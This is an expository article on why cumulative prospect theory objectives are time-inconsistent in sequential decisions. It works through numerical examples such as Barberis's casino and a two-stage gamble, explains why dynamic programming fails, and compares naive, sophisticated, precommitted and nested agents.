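# Time inconsistency of cumulative prospect theory objectives in sequential decision problems

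## Cumulative prospect theory and sequential decisions

Cumulative prospect theory (CPT) describes how people choose between gambles. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published it in 1992 as a revision of their 1979 prospect theory. It is among the best-known alternatives to expected utility theory, in which a person multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. In CPT, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point instead of as levels of wealth, and they multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight that usually differs from its probability.

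Ebert and Strack observe in *Until the Bitter End* that most work on CPT with probability weighting concerns single gambles. But many risky decisions come in sequence. An investor decides every day whether to hold or sell, and a gambler decides after every hand whether to play another. If an agent applies CPT to the total result of such a sequence, the plan it judged best at the start may no longer look best later, which economists call time inconsistency. Explaining how this can happen requires the CPT formula and the standard model of sequential decisions.

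### How CPT values a gamble

The valuation starts from a reference point, commonly the agent's present wealth, though some applications use expected wealth. Let x stand for the difference between an outcome and the reference point, so that positive x is a gain and negative x a loss. A value function v turns x into subjective worth. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, used a power function with two branches:

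v(x) = x^α for x ≥ 0

v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for x < 0

When α is below 1, the curve flattens away from the reference point in both directions. A gain of $200 is therefore worth less than twice a gain of $100, which favours caution among gains. Similarly, a loss of $200 is less than twice as bad as a loss of $100, which favours risk-taking among losses. When λ exceeds 1, losses count for more than gains of the same size, which is called loss aversion. When Tversky and Kahneman asked people how large a gain would make up for an even chance of losing $25, the median answer was $61. For a possible loss of $100, it was $202.

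The decision weights take more explaining. Arrange the outcomes of a gamble from worst to best, x₋ₘ < … < x₀ = 0 < … < xₙ, with probabilities p₋ₘ, …, pₙ. The CPT value of the gamble is the sum of πᵢv(xᵢ) over all outcomes, where

πᵢ = w⁺(pᵢ + … + pₙ) − w⁺(pᵢ₊₁ + … + pₙ) for gains

πᵢ = w⁻(p₋ₘ + … + pᵢ) − w⁻(p₋ₘ + … + pᵢ₋₁) for losses

For the best and the worst outcome the subtracted term is zero. To weight a gain, then, one takes the probability of doing at least that well and the probability of doing strictly better, passes each through the probability weighting function w⁺, and subtracts. Losses work in the same way from the other end, with "at least that badly" and "strictly worse", and with a weighting function of their own. Both functions rise from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1. Tversky and Kahneman gave them the form

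w⁺(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

and for w⁻ the same expression with δ in place of γ.

They fitted these forms to the choices of 25 graduate students, who chose between gambles and sure amounts of money over three one-hour sessions. The median estimates were α = 0.88 for both gains and losses, λ = 2.25, γ = 0.61 and δ = 0.69. With γ = 0.61, a 1% chance of a gain gets a weight of about 0.055, a 50% chance 0.42 and a 95% chance 0.79, so the function overweights small probabilities and underweights moderate and large ones. The students' median prices followed this pattern. They were $14 for a 5% chance of $100 and $78 for a 95% chance, compared with expected values of $5 and $95.

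The 1992 medians, which modellers have used ever since, came from only twenty-five students. Later data support the shape of the functions better than the exact values. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, pooled 607 estimates of λ and found a mean of 1.955, slightly below the original figure. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, pooled 812 estimates of the other parameters. Their average curvature for gains corresponds to an exponent of about 0.67, clearly more curved than the original 0.88, and they confirmed that people respond too weakly to differences in probability. They also found very large variation between studies, much of which they could not explain. The 1992 medians are best treated as a conventional benchmark, and any result that holds only at those values deserves some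 suspicion.

### A gamble worked by hand

Tversky and Kahneman illustrated their formula with one roll of a die. The player receives the number shown in dollars if it is even and pays that amount if it is odd. The six outcomes are equally likely, and the expected gain is 50 cents. The following calculation uses the median parameters.

| Outcome ($) | Probability | v(x) | Decision weight | Product |
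|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1/6 | −9.27 | 0.231 | −2.14 |
| −3 | 1/6 | −5.92 | 0.119 | −0.70 |
| −1 | 1/6 | −2.25 | 0.105 | −0.24 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1.84 | 0.085 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 1/6 | 3.39 | 0.097 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 4.84 | 0.239 | 1.16 |

The weight on winning $4, for instance, is w⁺(1/3) − w⁺(1/6) = 0.336 − 0.239 = 0.097. The products add up to about −1.44. The gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that has the same value to the agent, is a loss of about 60 cents. An agent with these parameters therefore turns down the gamble even though its expected payoff is positive.

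The value is negative mainly because of loss aversion. It would still be −1.23 with plain probabilities in place of the weights. The fourth column shows the effect of the weights. All six outcomes have the same probability, yet $6 gets more than twice the weight of $4, only because it is the best result available. The weighting emphasizes the extremes of a distribution over the middle. The weights also need not sum to 1 when a gamble mixes gains with losses (here they sum to 0.87), because w⁺ and w⁻ are separate functions.

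### Weights are not beliefs

Decision weights measure how much an event contributes to the appeal of a gamble, not how likely a person thinks the event is. Someone who gives a 1% chance a weight of 0.055 can therefore know that the chance is 1%. Kahneman and Tversky (1979) illustrate this with a bet on a fair coin: any reasonable person puts the probability of heads at one half, but the decision weight inferred from that person's choices is likely to be below one half. Barberis (2009), in *A Model of Casino Gambling*, makes the same point about lotteries: an agent who prefers a one-in-a-thousand chance of $5,000 to a sure $5 knows that the chance is exactly one in a thousand. In real life, people may also overestimate the probability of rare events, which is a separate error that adds to the overweighting.

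It is now less certain that this is right about people. Imai and colleagues cite an experiment in which Ryan Oprea removed the risk from the choices but kept their complexity, and subjects showed the same insensitivity to likelihood. Some of what looks like a taste for long shots may therefore be difficulty with complicated options. This doubt concerns human psychology and does not affect the formal theory. An agent defined by the CPT formula knows every probability correctly and learns nothing false, but still applies CPT's probability weighting. Tversky and Kahneman proposed the theory to describe how people choose, and expressly not as a standard for how they should choose.

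### Why the probabilities are cumulative

The 1979 theory weighted the probability of each outcome separately, which is simpler but can rank a worse gamble above a better one. For example, a gamble with a 5% chance of $100 and a 5% chance of $99 is clearly worse than one with a 10% chance of $100, since it only replaces some of the $100 prizes with $99. But w⁺(0.05) is 0.132 and w⁺(0.10) is only 0.186, so weighting each outcome separately gives the worse gamble a score of 15.1 and the better one 10.7. The worse gamble scores higher because splitting the prize into two slightly different prizes makes the agent inflate a small probability twice.

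Choosing gambles like these violates stochastic dominance, the principle that an agent should not prefer B to A when, for every amount of money, A offers at least as good a chance of getting that amount or more. Kahneman and Tversky proved that only an essentially linear weighting function could avoid this problem. They therefore assumed that people notice dominated options and discard them before valuing the rest. This assumption was somewhat ad hoc, and it still allowed cycles in which a person prefers A to B and B to C even though C dominates A.

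Cumulative weights remove the difficulty at its root. One can see why by rearranging the sum for gains into the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* gives for theories of this family:

V⁺ = Σ [v(xᵢ) − v(xᵢ₋₁)] · w⁺(probability of xᵢ or more)

When gains are ranked from smallest to largest, each adds a positive increment of value over the one below it, and the agent multiplies that increment by the weighted probability of receiving at least that gain. If one gamble dominates another, each of these probabilities is at least as large. Because w⁺ is increasing, each term is then at least as large too, and so is the total. A symmetric argument applies to losses. In the example, the $99 prize now receives a weight of only 0.186 − 0.132, and the gamble with two prizes scores 10.69, against 10.72 for the other gamble. An agent can therefore distort probabilities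 heavily and still never choose a dominated gamble. But because weights are calculated as differences, the weight of an outcome depends on the other outcomes that were possible, which matters when gambles unfold over time.

### States, actions and returns

The usual model of choice over time is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step an agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The probabilities of the reward and the new state depend only on the current state and action. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (Lepel and Barakat, 2024) uses the simplest setting, in which the process ends after a fixed number of steps H. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It can depend on the current state alone or also on the time and the whole history, and it can be randomized. The return is the sum of all rewards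 along one trajectory, r₀ + r₁ + … + r_(H−1). Because the process is random, each policy produces a probability distribution of returns.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn policies from rewards, ordinarily ranks policies by expected return. Expected return has a property that makes long problems manageable. Write Jₜ(s) for the state value: the best expected total reward still obtainable from state s at time t. Then

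Jₜ(s) = maxₐ E[ r + Jₜ₊₁(s′) ]

where s′ is the next state and J is zero once the process has ended. This is a Bellman recursion, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, put the idea in words: under an optimal policy a state is worth the expected return of the best action available in it.

Suppose a firm owns a prospecting licence. It can sell the licence for $2 million or survey the ground, and the survey is equally likely to turn out well or badly. After a good survey, the firm can sell for $8 million or drill, with equal chances of making $20 million or nothing. After a bad survey, it can pay $4 million to restore the site and leave, or drill, with equal chances of breaking even or losing $10 million.

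We solve the problem backwards from the last decision. After a good survey, drilling is worth ½ · 20 + ½ · 0 = 10 and selling is worth 8, so the state is worth 10. After a bad survey, drilling is worth −5 and leaving is worth −4, so the state is worth −4. Surveying is therefore worth ½ · 10 + ½ · (−4) = 3, which is more than the 2 from selling the licence immediately. The best policy is to survey, then drill if the result is good and leave if it is bad. As a check, this policy returns 20 with probability 1/4, 0 with probability 1/4 and −4 with probability 1/2, so the mean is again 3.

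The firm never compared complete plans. It chose an action for each state once and passed a single number back to the previous step. This works because an overall expectation is an average of conditional expectations. Raising the expected result after a good survey therefore raises the overall expected result by exactly half as much, whatever the firm does after a bad one. This recursion avoids little work when there are two decisions, but with hundreds of steps there are far too many complete plans to compare, and the recursion makes an exact solution feasible.

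### Stopping problems and the casino

The simplest sequential problems offer only two actions, continue and stop. For example, an investor decides when to sell an asset, or the holder of an option decides when to exercise it. In these stopping problems, the agent cannot influence how the process moves, so a policy is just a plan for when to stop. Ebert and Strack require this plan to rely only on past observations. An investor can plan to sell when the price first reaches 120, but not to sell at the highest price of the year.

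Barberis built a stopping problem that has become a standard test case for CPT. A casino is open at dates 0, 1, …, T, which together represent one evening. At date 0 it offers a gambler a 50:50 bet to win or lose a fixed sum h. If the gambler refuses, the game ends. If the gambler accepts, the bet is played out and the casino makes the same offer at the next date. The gambler can leave at any date with the winnings or losses so far, and must leave at date T. The game resembles blackjack, where a competent player wins nearly half of the rounds, and Barberis reports similar results when the gambler's chance of winning each bet is only 0.46.

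This is a very small MDP. The state consists of the date and the accumulated winnings, and one can draw the states as a tree in which each win leads one step up and each loss one step down. For T = 5, the tree has 15 points at which the gambler must decide. There are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 ways to mark each point "play" or "leave", but many of them give the same plan because they differ only at points the gambler never reaches.

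Barberis keeps the reference point fixed throughout the evening at the gambler's wealth on entering the casino, so gains and losses are measured over the whole visit. His reason is that people ask a friend back from the casino how much he won in total, not how much he won on each hand.

Any plan now produces a gamble over final results. With T = 5 and h = $10, consider the plan to play to the end unless the first three bets all win, and in that case to leave with $30. Counting the paths through the tree gives $30 with probability 7/32, $10 with 9/32, −$10 with 10/32, −$30 with 5/32 and −$50 with 1/32. The mean is zero because every bet is fair. The CPT formula applies to these five outcomes as it did to the die. With the 1992 median parameters, it gives the plan a value of about −10.2, compared with 0 for staying out of the casino.

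The same procedure works for any MDP. Add up the rewards along each trajectory, find the distribution of the totals that a policy produces, and apply the value function and the weights once, to that distribution. For a return X, which may take a continuum of values, Lepel and Barakat write the result as

C(X) = ∫₀^∞ w⁺(P(u⁺(X) > z)) dz − ∫₀^∞ w⁻(P(u⁻(X) > z)) dz

Here u⁺(X) is the subjective worth of the return when it exceeds the reference point and zero otherwise, and u⁻(X) is the size of the subjective loss when the return falls below the reference point. For a gamble with finitely many outcomes, the integrals reduce to the weighted sums above. If the weighting functions leave probabilities unchanged, the value function is the identity and the reference point is zero, then C(X) is the expected return. The problem is otherwise standard. The aim is to find the policy with the highest C(r₀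 + r₁ + … + r_(H−1)) among all policies, including history-dependent and randomized ones. This objective is the CPT value of the return's distribution, and Lepel and Barakat note that it satisfies no Bellman equation.

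## Why the value of a whole trajectory has no Bellman recursion

The prospecting firm could decide whether to drill after a good survey without considering what it would have done after a bad one. An agent that maximises the CPT value of its return cannot plan for each situation separately in this way. When it plans at the start, its best action for one situation can depend on what it would receive in others. Once those other situations can no longer occur, the agent may prefer a different action.

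### A definition of time inconsistency

Suppose an agent starts with a complete plan, which gives an action for every situation that may arise. Later, it works out the best plan for the rest of the problem. Hu and Zhou (2024), in *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, call the agent's preferences time-inconsistent if the two plans give different actions for some situation that both cover.

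Read literally, this also counts an agent as time-inconsistent if it merely switches between two equally good plans. Cohen and Elliott (2018), in *Time consistency and moving horizons in risk measures*, therefore compare values instead of actions. They call an agent time-consistent if, at every time, the plan it then thinks best is worth no more to it than the course it will actually follow.

They also prove that an agent's optimal plans are time-consistent for every set of available plans exactly when its valuation passes the following test. If two plans agree up to time t, and the first is at least as good as the second at time t whatever has happened by then, the first must also be at least as good at every earlier time. A valuation with a Bellman recursion always passes, because raising the value of a later state never lowers the value of an earlier one. A valuation that fails the test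 therefore has no Bellman recursion.

To apply the test to CPT, one has to say how the agent values plans later on. The usual assumption is that it applies the same formula to the probabilities as they then stand and keeps its reference point where it was. (A reference point that moves creates a further inconsistency of its own.)

### Planning to gamble and then taking the money

A two-stage game ends after the first stage with probability 0.75, paying nothing. With probability 0.25 the agent reaches the second stage, where it chooses between $3,000 for sure and a gamble that pays $4,000 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. Kahneman and Tversky gave their subjects this second-stage choice in 1979.

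All outcomes are gains, so only two of Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters matter, α = 0.88 and γ = 0.61. The values of the two prizes are

v(3,000) = 3,000^0.88 = 1,147.8

v(4,000) = 4,000^0.88 = 1,478.5

Seen from the start, the plan to gamble gives a 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 chance of $4,000, and the plan to take the sure sum gives a 0.25 chance of $3,000. On arrival the chances are 0.8 and 1. The weights are

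w⁺(0.20) = 0.3747 / (0.3747 + 0.8727)^(1/0.61) = 0.3747 / 1.4368 = 0.2608

w⁺(0.25) = 0.4293 / (0.4293 + 0.8390)^(1/0.61) = 0.4293 / 1.4765 = 0.2907

w⁺(0.80) = 0.8727 / (0.8727 + 0.3747)^(1/0.61) = 0.8727 / 1.4368 = 0.6074

Multiplying each weight by the value of its prize gives the CPT value. Raising that to the power 1/0.88 gives the certainty equivalent.

| Time of valuation | Option | Chance of prize | Weight | CPT value | Certainty equivalent |
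|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Gamble for $4,000 | 0.20 | 0.2608 | 385.5 | $868 |
| Start | Take $3,000 | 0.25 | 0.2907 | 333.7 | $737 |
| On arrival | Gamble for $4,000 | 0.80 | 0.6074 | 898.1 | $2,270 |
| On arrival | Take $3,000 | 1.00 | 1.0000 | 1,147.8 | $3,000 |

At the start the agent plans to gamble. If it reaches the second stage, it takes the $3,000.

This fails Cohen and Elliott's test. After the first stage, the plan to take the sure sum is at least as good as the plan to gamble in every case. It is better if the agent has reached the choice, and otherwise both plans pay nothing. Before the first stage, however, it is worse. So no Bellman recursion over states can reproduce the CPT value of the return. An agent that worked backwards anyway would choose the sure sum at the second stage and so follow a plan worth $737 at the start, although one worth $868 was available. Outsiders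 may be able to exploit this difference in value.

The reversal occurs across a range of parameters. With γ = 0.61, it occurs for any α between about 0.38 and 1.73. That range includes the flatter curve in the meta-analysis by Imai and colleagues, and α = 1, where the value function for gains is linear. With α = 0.88, it still occurs when the weighting is as mild as γ = 0.9. The reversal disappears when probabilities are unweighted. The gamble then scores 295.7 against 287.0 at the start and 1,182.8 against 1,147.8 on arrival, so the agent gambles as planned.

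### Where the calculation breaks

An expected value is linear in the probabilities, so the first-stage probability of 0.25 multiplies both options' expected values and cancels when one compares them. The prospecting firm relied on the same linearity when it used the tower property to average conditional expectations.

Weighted probabilities do not multiply across stages in this way. The weight on a 0.2 chance is 0.2608, but w⁺(0.25) × w⁺(0.8) is only 0.1766, so the first-stage probability no longer cancels. Evaluated from the start, the gamble's prize has 90% of the weight of the sure sum (0.2608/0.2907), but on arrival at the second stage it has only 61%. The value of $3,000 is 78% of the value of $4,000, which lies between these two ratios, so the agent prefers the gamble at the start and the sure sum on arrival. This happens because the weighting function is fairly flat between 0.2 and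 0.25 but steep just below certainty, so giving up certainty reduces the weight by a much larger proportion than the same proportional cut to a small chance.

Barberis describes the same effect in his casino model. When the gambler arrives, the chance of winning five bets in a row is 1/32, but with γ = 0.61 the gambler gives it a weight of about 0.10. After four wins, the chance of completing the run is 1/2, which gets a weight of only 0.42. The weight on the prize has gone from more than three times its probability to less than its probability, although the gambler knew the odds throughout. Hu, Obłój and Zhou (2021), in *When to Quit Gambling, if You Must!*, point out that neither standard method for stopping problems works as a result. Dynamic programming, which solves a problem backwards by a Bellman recursion, fails because of the time inconsistency, and the martingale method fails because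 it needs the tower property, which does not hold here.

The branches that did not occur matter in a second way. Change the game so that it pays $5,000 when it ends after the first stage, and leave the second stage exactly as it was. The $5,000 is now the best outcome under either plan and contributes the same amount to both, so it cancels. What remains is

sure sum: [1 − w⁺(0.75)] × v(3,000) = 0.4317 × 1,147.8 = 495.5

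gamble: [w⁺(0.95) − w⁺(0.75)] × v(4,000) = 0.2249 × 1,478.5 = 332.6

Now the agent plans from the start to take the sure sum. The second stage offers the same options at the same odds in both games, but the best plan for it depends on a payment that the agent can no longer receive after reaching that stage. A recursion that assigns one best action to each state cannot account for that payment.

Among weighting functions, the power function w(p) = p^k comes closest to avoiding the problem. It makes w(0.2)/w(0.25) equal to w(0.8), which removes the reversal in the first game. But in the game with the $5,000 branch, the corresponding ratios differ again. With k = 0.5, they are 0.81 at the start and 0.89 on arrival, so a sure sum of $3,500 would produce a reversal.

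### Curved values and weighted probabilities

The lack of a Bellman recursion has long been an obstacle in reinforcement learning, and it is why *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2015) used a gradient method. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradient Search* (2018) calls a Bellman equation for CPT formidable because the CPT value is non-convex. This explanation is too broad, because the S-shaped value function is also non-convex but causes a much milder problem on its own.

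To see this, keep the value function with its loss aversion of 2.25 but use plain probabilities. An agent that has won and lost nothing so far refuses a 50:50 bet of $100, which is worth −36.0 to it. An agent that is already $100 down accepts the same bet, because leaving is worth −129.5 and betting is worth −119.1. The best action depends on past rewards, so a recursion over the original states goes wrong. But the missing information is a single number. Add the accumulated reward z to the state, and the recursion becomes

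Uₜ(s, z) = maxₐ E[ Uₜ₊₁(s′, z + r) ]

with U(s, z) = v(z) once the process has ended. This is an ordinary Bellman recursion, and the agent that follows it is time-consistent. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, trace the technique in reinforcement learning to Bäuerle and Ott, who used it in 2011 for a measure of tail risk. It can be expensive, since z may take a great many values even when the original problem has few states.

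Adding accumulated reward to the state does not remove the time inconsistency that probability weighting causes. In the $3,000 game, the agent's accumulated reward on arrival is always zero, so recording it changes nothing. In Barberis's casino, the state already includes the gambler's winnings, and the inconsistency remains.

The enlarged state is still useful to an agent that can commit to a plan. Lepel and Barakat prove that, when rewards depend only on the state and action, any policy based on the full history has a counterpart that depends only on the state, the time and the accumulated reward, and has the same distribution of returns. For each combination of these three, the counterpart assigns each action the probability that the original policy gives it on average. The enlarged state therefore contains everything the agent needs to carry out an optimal plan, but it does not allow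 the agent to find that plan by working backwards.

### What dynamic programming can optimise

CPT is one of many ways to assign a number to a distribution of returns. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, asked which of these objectives dynamic programming can optimise exactly. Their recursion passes back the whole distribution of future reward under the best action, rather than a single value. An objective qualifies only if this recursion optimises it in every MDP with finitely many states and actions, a fixed horizon and no discounting, without adding accumulated reward to the state.

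Any objective that qualifies must have two properties. The first is independence, which means that if distribution A is better than B, mixing both with the same third distribution in the same proportions must not reverse the ranking. The second is translation, which means that adding the same amount to every outcome of A and B must not reverse it either. Marthe and colleagues prove each property necessary by constructing a two-step problem where the recursion gives the wrong answer if the property fails. Their counterexample for independence has the structure of the $3,000 game, where chance leads either to a choice between A and B or to something else. In their counterexample for translation, the agent collects a fixed reward before it chooses.

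The two properties leave very little. A classical theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern implies that a continuous objective with the independence property ranks distributions by an expected utility E[f(X)]. Now let φ(h) be the sure amount that is exactly as good as an even chance of 0 or h. By the translation property, the two must remain equally good after one adds any amount x to every outcome:

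½f(x) + ½f(x + h) = f(x + φ(h))

Differentiating twice with respect to h and then setting h = 0 gives f″(x) = c·f′(x) for some constant c. Only straight lines and exponentials satisfy this equation. The continuous objectives that dynamic programming can optimise are therefore the mean and the exponential utility

(1/λ) log E[exp(λX)]

along with any objective that ranks distributions in the same way as one of these. The exponential works because exp(λ(z + X)) equals exp(λz) × exp(λX). Past reward multiplies every option by the same factor and cannot affect the choice. With discounting the exponential loses this advantage, unless one adjusts its exponent at every step.

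CPT's probability weighting violates independence, and its value function violates translation. A Bellman recursion requires both properties even when the objective is discontinuous, so dropping the continuity assumption does not help. Using an exponential value function does not help either, since Lepel and Barakat construct cases with such a function in which no policy based only on state and time is optimal.

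Later work by Ávila Pires and colleagues allows the state to include accumulated reward. They show that a recursion over return distributions can then optimise any expected utility when the horizon is finite and there is no discounting. They identify a condition called "indifference to mixtures", which means that if one set of continuations is at least as good as another from every starting situation, it must stay at least as good when chance picks the starting situation. They prove that without this condition there is always some MDP in which choosing the best action at each step fails. CPT violates the condition in the $3,000 game, so their extension does not cover CPT. It does include an objective slightly beyond expected utility, which scores 1 if the return is certain not to be negative and 0 otherwise.

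An objective without a recursion of its own may still have a good substitute for one. Conditional value at risk, the average return over a given worst fraction of cases, is not indifferent to mixtures, but one can write it as the maximum of a family of expected utilities indexed by a number c. One can then solve the problem for each c and keep the best answer. For this and similar measures, *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (Marthe, Bounan and colleagues, 2025) instead computes the optimal policies for the exponential utility at all risk-averse parameter values. There are finitely many of these policies, and the paper uses them as approximations.

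The exact method for conditional value at risk does not carry over to CPT, because a maximum of expected utilities is always convex in the probabilities, while the 1992 weighting function is concave for small probabilities. Finding the best plan under CPT instead requires methods that search over distributions of the final result.

### Other reasons to abandon a plan

Changing a plan in response to new information need not be inconsistent. Suppose an agent that maximises expected money plans to gamble for the $4,000, but discovers on arrival that the chance of winning is 0.6 instead of 0.8. The gamble is now worth $2,400 on average instead of $3,200, so the agent takes the sure sum. If it had foreseen this discovery at the start, it would have included the switch in its plan. The CPT agent, by contrast, foresaw reaching the second stage and planned what to do there, but no longer wants to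 follow that plan when it arrives.

The best-known time inconsistency in economics comes from hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over the first days of delay and more slowly afterwards. Suppose a person divides the value of any sum by 1 + 0.25t, where t is the delay in days. Then $110 in 31 days is worth $12.57 today and $100 in 30 days is worth $11.76, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. Thirty days later, the $110 is still a day away and worth $88, so the person takes the $100 available immediately.

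This closely resembles the $3,000 game. In both cases two options share a common factor, a delay or a probability, and removing it changes how they compare. But the causes are different, as Barberis stresses and Hu and Zhou do too. The impatient person reverses the plan because time passes, even with no risk involved. The CPT agent does not discount. Its preferences change because uncertainty resolves, so it would reverse its plan even if both stages of the game took place within the same second. Hu and Zhou add that an agent who trades off mean return against variance is time-inconsistent for a related reason, since variance is not linear in the probabilities either.

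## Naive, precommitted, sophisticated and nested agents

A CPT agent in the $3,000 game plans to gamble but prefers the sure sum once it reaches the choice. CPT ranks distributions but has no rule for an agent whose ranking has changed, so it does not determine what the agent then does. Economists have described several kinds of agent that handle the change differently. Each gives up one of three principles of sequential choice that seem reasonable individually but cannot all hold under CPT.

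### Three principles that imply independence

Dynamic consistency requires an agent to carry out the plan it judged best at the start. Consequentialism requires it to consider only what can still happen. Reduction requires it to judge a gamble with several stages only by the probabilities of its final outcomes, so a 25% chance of an 80% chance of winning counts as a 20% chance of winning.

Together the three principles imply the independence axiom, which CPT violates. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice* (Gul and Lantto, 1990) sets out the argument with two decision trees. In the small tree, the agent chooses between gambles p and q. In the large tree, chance leads to that same choice with probability α and otherwise gives the agent a third gamble, r.

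1. Suppose the agent chooses p in the small tree.
2. By consequentialism, it also chooses p if it reaches the choice in the large tree, because the remaining options are the same.
3. By dynamic consistency, the plan to choose p was then at least as good at the start as the plan to choose q.
4. By reduction, these plans are simply the gambles αp + (1 − α)r and αq + (1 − α)r, so the agent must rank the one containing p at least as high.

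In the $3,000 game, p is a sure $3,000, q is an 80% chance of $4,000, r is $0 and α is 0.25. A CPT agent prefers p to q but also prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, so it must reject at least one of the last three steps.

The economist Peter Hammond proved the general result in 1988 from premises about behaviour alone. *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (Hammond, 1991) restates them as three premises. First, the theory must cover every finite decision tree. Second, at any point in a tree, the agent must act as it would if the rest of the tree were the whole problem. Third, if two trees offer the same set of final probability distributions, the agent must select the same distributions from both. These premises yield the independence axiom and a complete and transitive preference ordering, which other versions of the argument assume. Adding a continuity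 condition yields expected utility.

Hammond uses "consequentialism" for the premise about equivalent trees, which includes reduction. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, uses it in the narrower sense given above and treats reduction separately, which makes it easier to see which assumptions can be dropped.

### What each agent gives up

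A naive agent gives up dynamic consistency without knowing it. At every step it finds the plan that looks best from there, takes the first action and expects to follow the rest. At the next step it plans again and may choose differently.

A sophisticated agent also gives up dynamic consistency, but it foresees how its preferences will change. It discards every plan it would later abandon and picks the best of those that remain. Karni and Safra (1990), in *Behaviorally consistent optimal stopping rules*, applied this idea to stopping problems. Their condition, behavioural consistency, requires only that the agent carry out the plan it adopts, which need not be the one it likes best. One can treat the agent at each decision as a separate player and look for an equilibrium between these players.

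A precommitted agent chooses the best plan at the start and carries it out even if it would later choose differently. Its actions violate consequentialism, because they can depend on branches that did not occur. An outside constraint may hold it to the plan. Barberis gives the example of a gambler who brings little cash to the casino and leaves the bank card at home. Such a constraint changes the decision tree by removing options. The agent's later preferences may still be consequentialist, but it can no longer act on them.

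A nested agent values the last gamble with the CPT formula, replaces that gamble with its certainty equivalent, and applies the formula again one step earlier. This restores a Bellman recursion, so the agent ignores branches that did not occur and still carries out its plans. But the agent gives up reduction, meaning that it may value a two-stage gamble differently from a one-stage gamble with the same final probabilities.

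Three of the four agents predate prospect theory. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, studied people who spread consumption over time and discount the future at a non-constant rate. A person who does not notice the resulting inconsistency is a "spendthrift", which corresponds to the naive agent. A person who notices it can precommit, either irrevocably or by arranging a penalty for deviating from the plan, or can choose a plan that takes future disobedience into account, as the sophisticated agent does. Hu and Zhou (2025), in *Equilibrium Policy on Dividend and Capital Injection under Time-inconsistent Preferences*, also divide agents by whether they are aware of the inconsistency and whether they can commit. Strotz left out risk, so his analysis has no multi-stage gambles to reduce and no counterpart to the nested agent.

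The usual classification of agents choosing under risk draws on Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989). Expected-utility maximisers satisfy reduction, consequentialism and dynamic consistency. Among agents that violate independence but accept reduction, Etchart-Vincent distinguishes myopic and sophisticated agents, which satisfy consequentialism, from resolute agents, which stick to their plans. The myopic agent is the naive agent, and the resolute agent follows the same policy as the precommitted one. Machina's preferred agent is also resolute, although it needs no willpower.

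### The $3,000 game with each agent

The game as described has no decision before the second stage, so naive and sophisticated agents act alike. Adding an initial choice between playing the game and receiving $800 for sure makes their behavior differ.

The naive agent values the game at $868 because it expects to gamble. It turns down the $800, but if it reaches the second stage, it takes the $3,000, a plan that was worth only $737 to it at the start. The sophisticated agent knows that it would take the $3,000, so it values the game at $737 and accepts the $800. The precommitted agent plays and gambles, following the plan it valued at $868 at the start.

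The nested agent first compares the options at the second stage, where the sure sum is worth $3,000 and the gamble $2,270. At the start, it values a 25% chance of $3,000 at $737 and a 25% chance of $2,270 at $558. It therefore plans from the beginning to take the sure sum, and it prefers the $800 to the game.

| Agent | Gives up | Plan if it plays | Choice at second stage | $800 or the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
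| Naive | Dynamic consistency, unknowingly | Gamble | $3,000 | Game |
| Sophisticated | Dynamic consistency, knowingly | Take $3,000 | $3,000 | $800 |
| Precommitted | Consequentialism | Gamble | Gamble | Game |
| Nested | Reduction | Take $3,000 | $3,000 | $800 |

The sophisticated and nested agents make the same choices here for different reasons. Their choices differ if the $3,000 option is removed, so that anyone who reaches the second stage has to gamble. The sophisticated agent then has no later choice to anticipate, so it treats the game as a 20% chance of $4,000, worth $868, and plays. The nested agent still values the game at $558 and takes the $800.

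Now remove the $800 and suppose that someone offers to bind the agent to its plan. The naive agent would pay nothing, since it expects to gamble anyway. The nested agent would also pay nothing, since it already does what it planned. Only the sophisticated agent has a reason to pay, and the amount depends on when the fee is due. If it must pay in advance and still measures gains and losses from its wealth before the fee, the most it will pay, c, satisfies

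w⁺(0.2) × (4,000 − c)^0.88 − 2.25 × w⁻(0.8) × c^0.88 = 333.7

The right-hand side is the value of the uncommitted game. With the 1992 medians, w⁻(0.8) is 0.669 and c is just over $50. This is much less than $131, the difference between the two certainty equivalents, because the agent is loss-averse and has an 80% chance of winning nothing and losing the fee. If the fee is due only when the agent wins the $4,000, it will pay up to $605, or about $121 on average.

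After paying a $50 fee to commit to the gamble, the agent has a 20% chance of $3,950 and an 80% chance of losing $50. Gambling without the fee would have given it a better distribution, and only its own later preference prevented this. Etchart-Vincent counts such fees as a cost of precommitment and notes that a sophisticated agent may choose a stochastically dominated strategy. Outsiders can profit by selling commitment to such agents.

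### What an observer can see

A sophisticated agent never breaks a plan it has adopted. In the $3,000 game, it plans in advance to take the sure sum and does so. But its preferences still change. At the start it would rather gamble, and it adopts the other plan only because gambling is not feasible for it. It is time-inconsistent by Cohen and Elliott's definition because it values the plan it thinks best more highly than the one it will follow.

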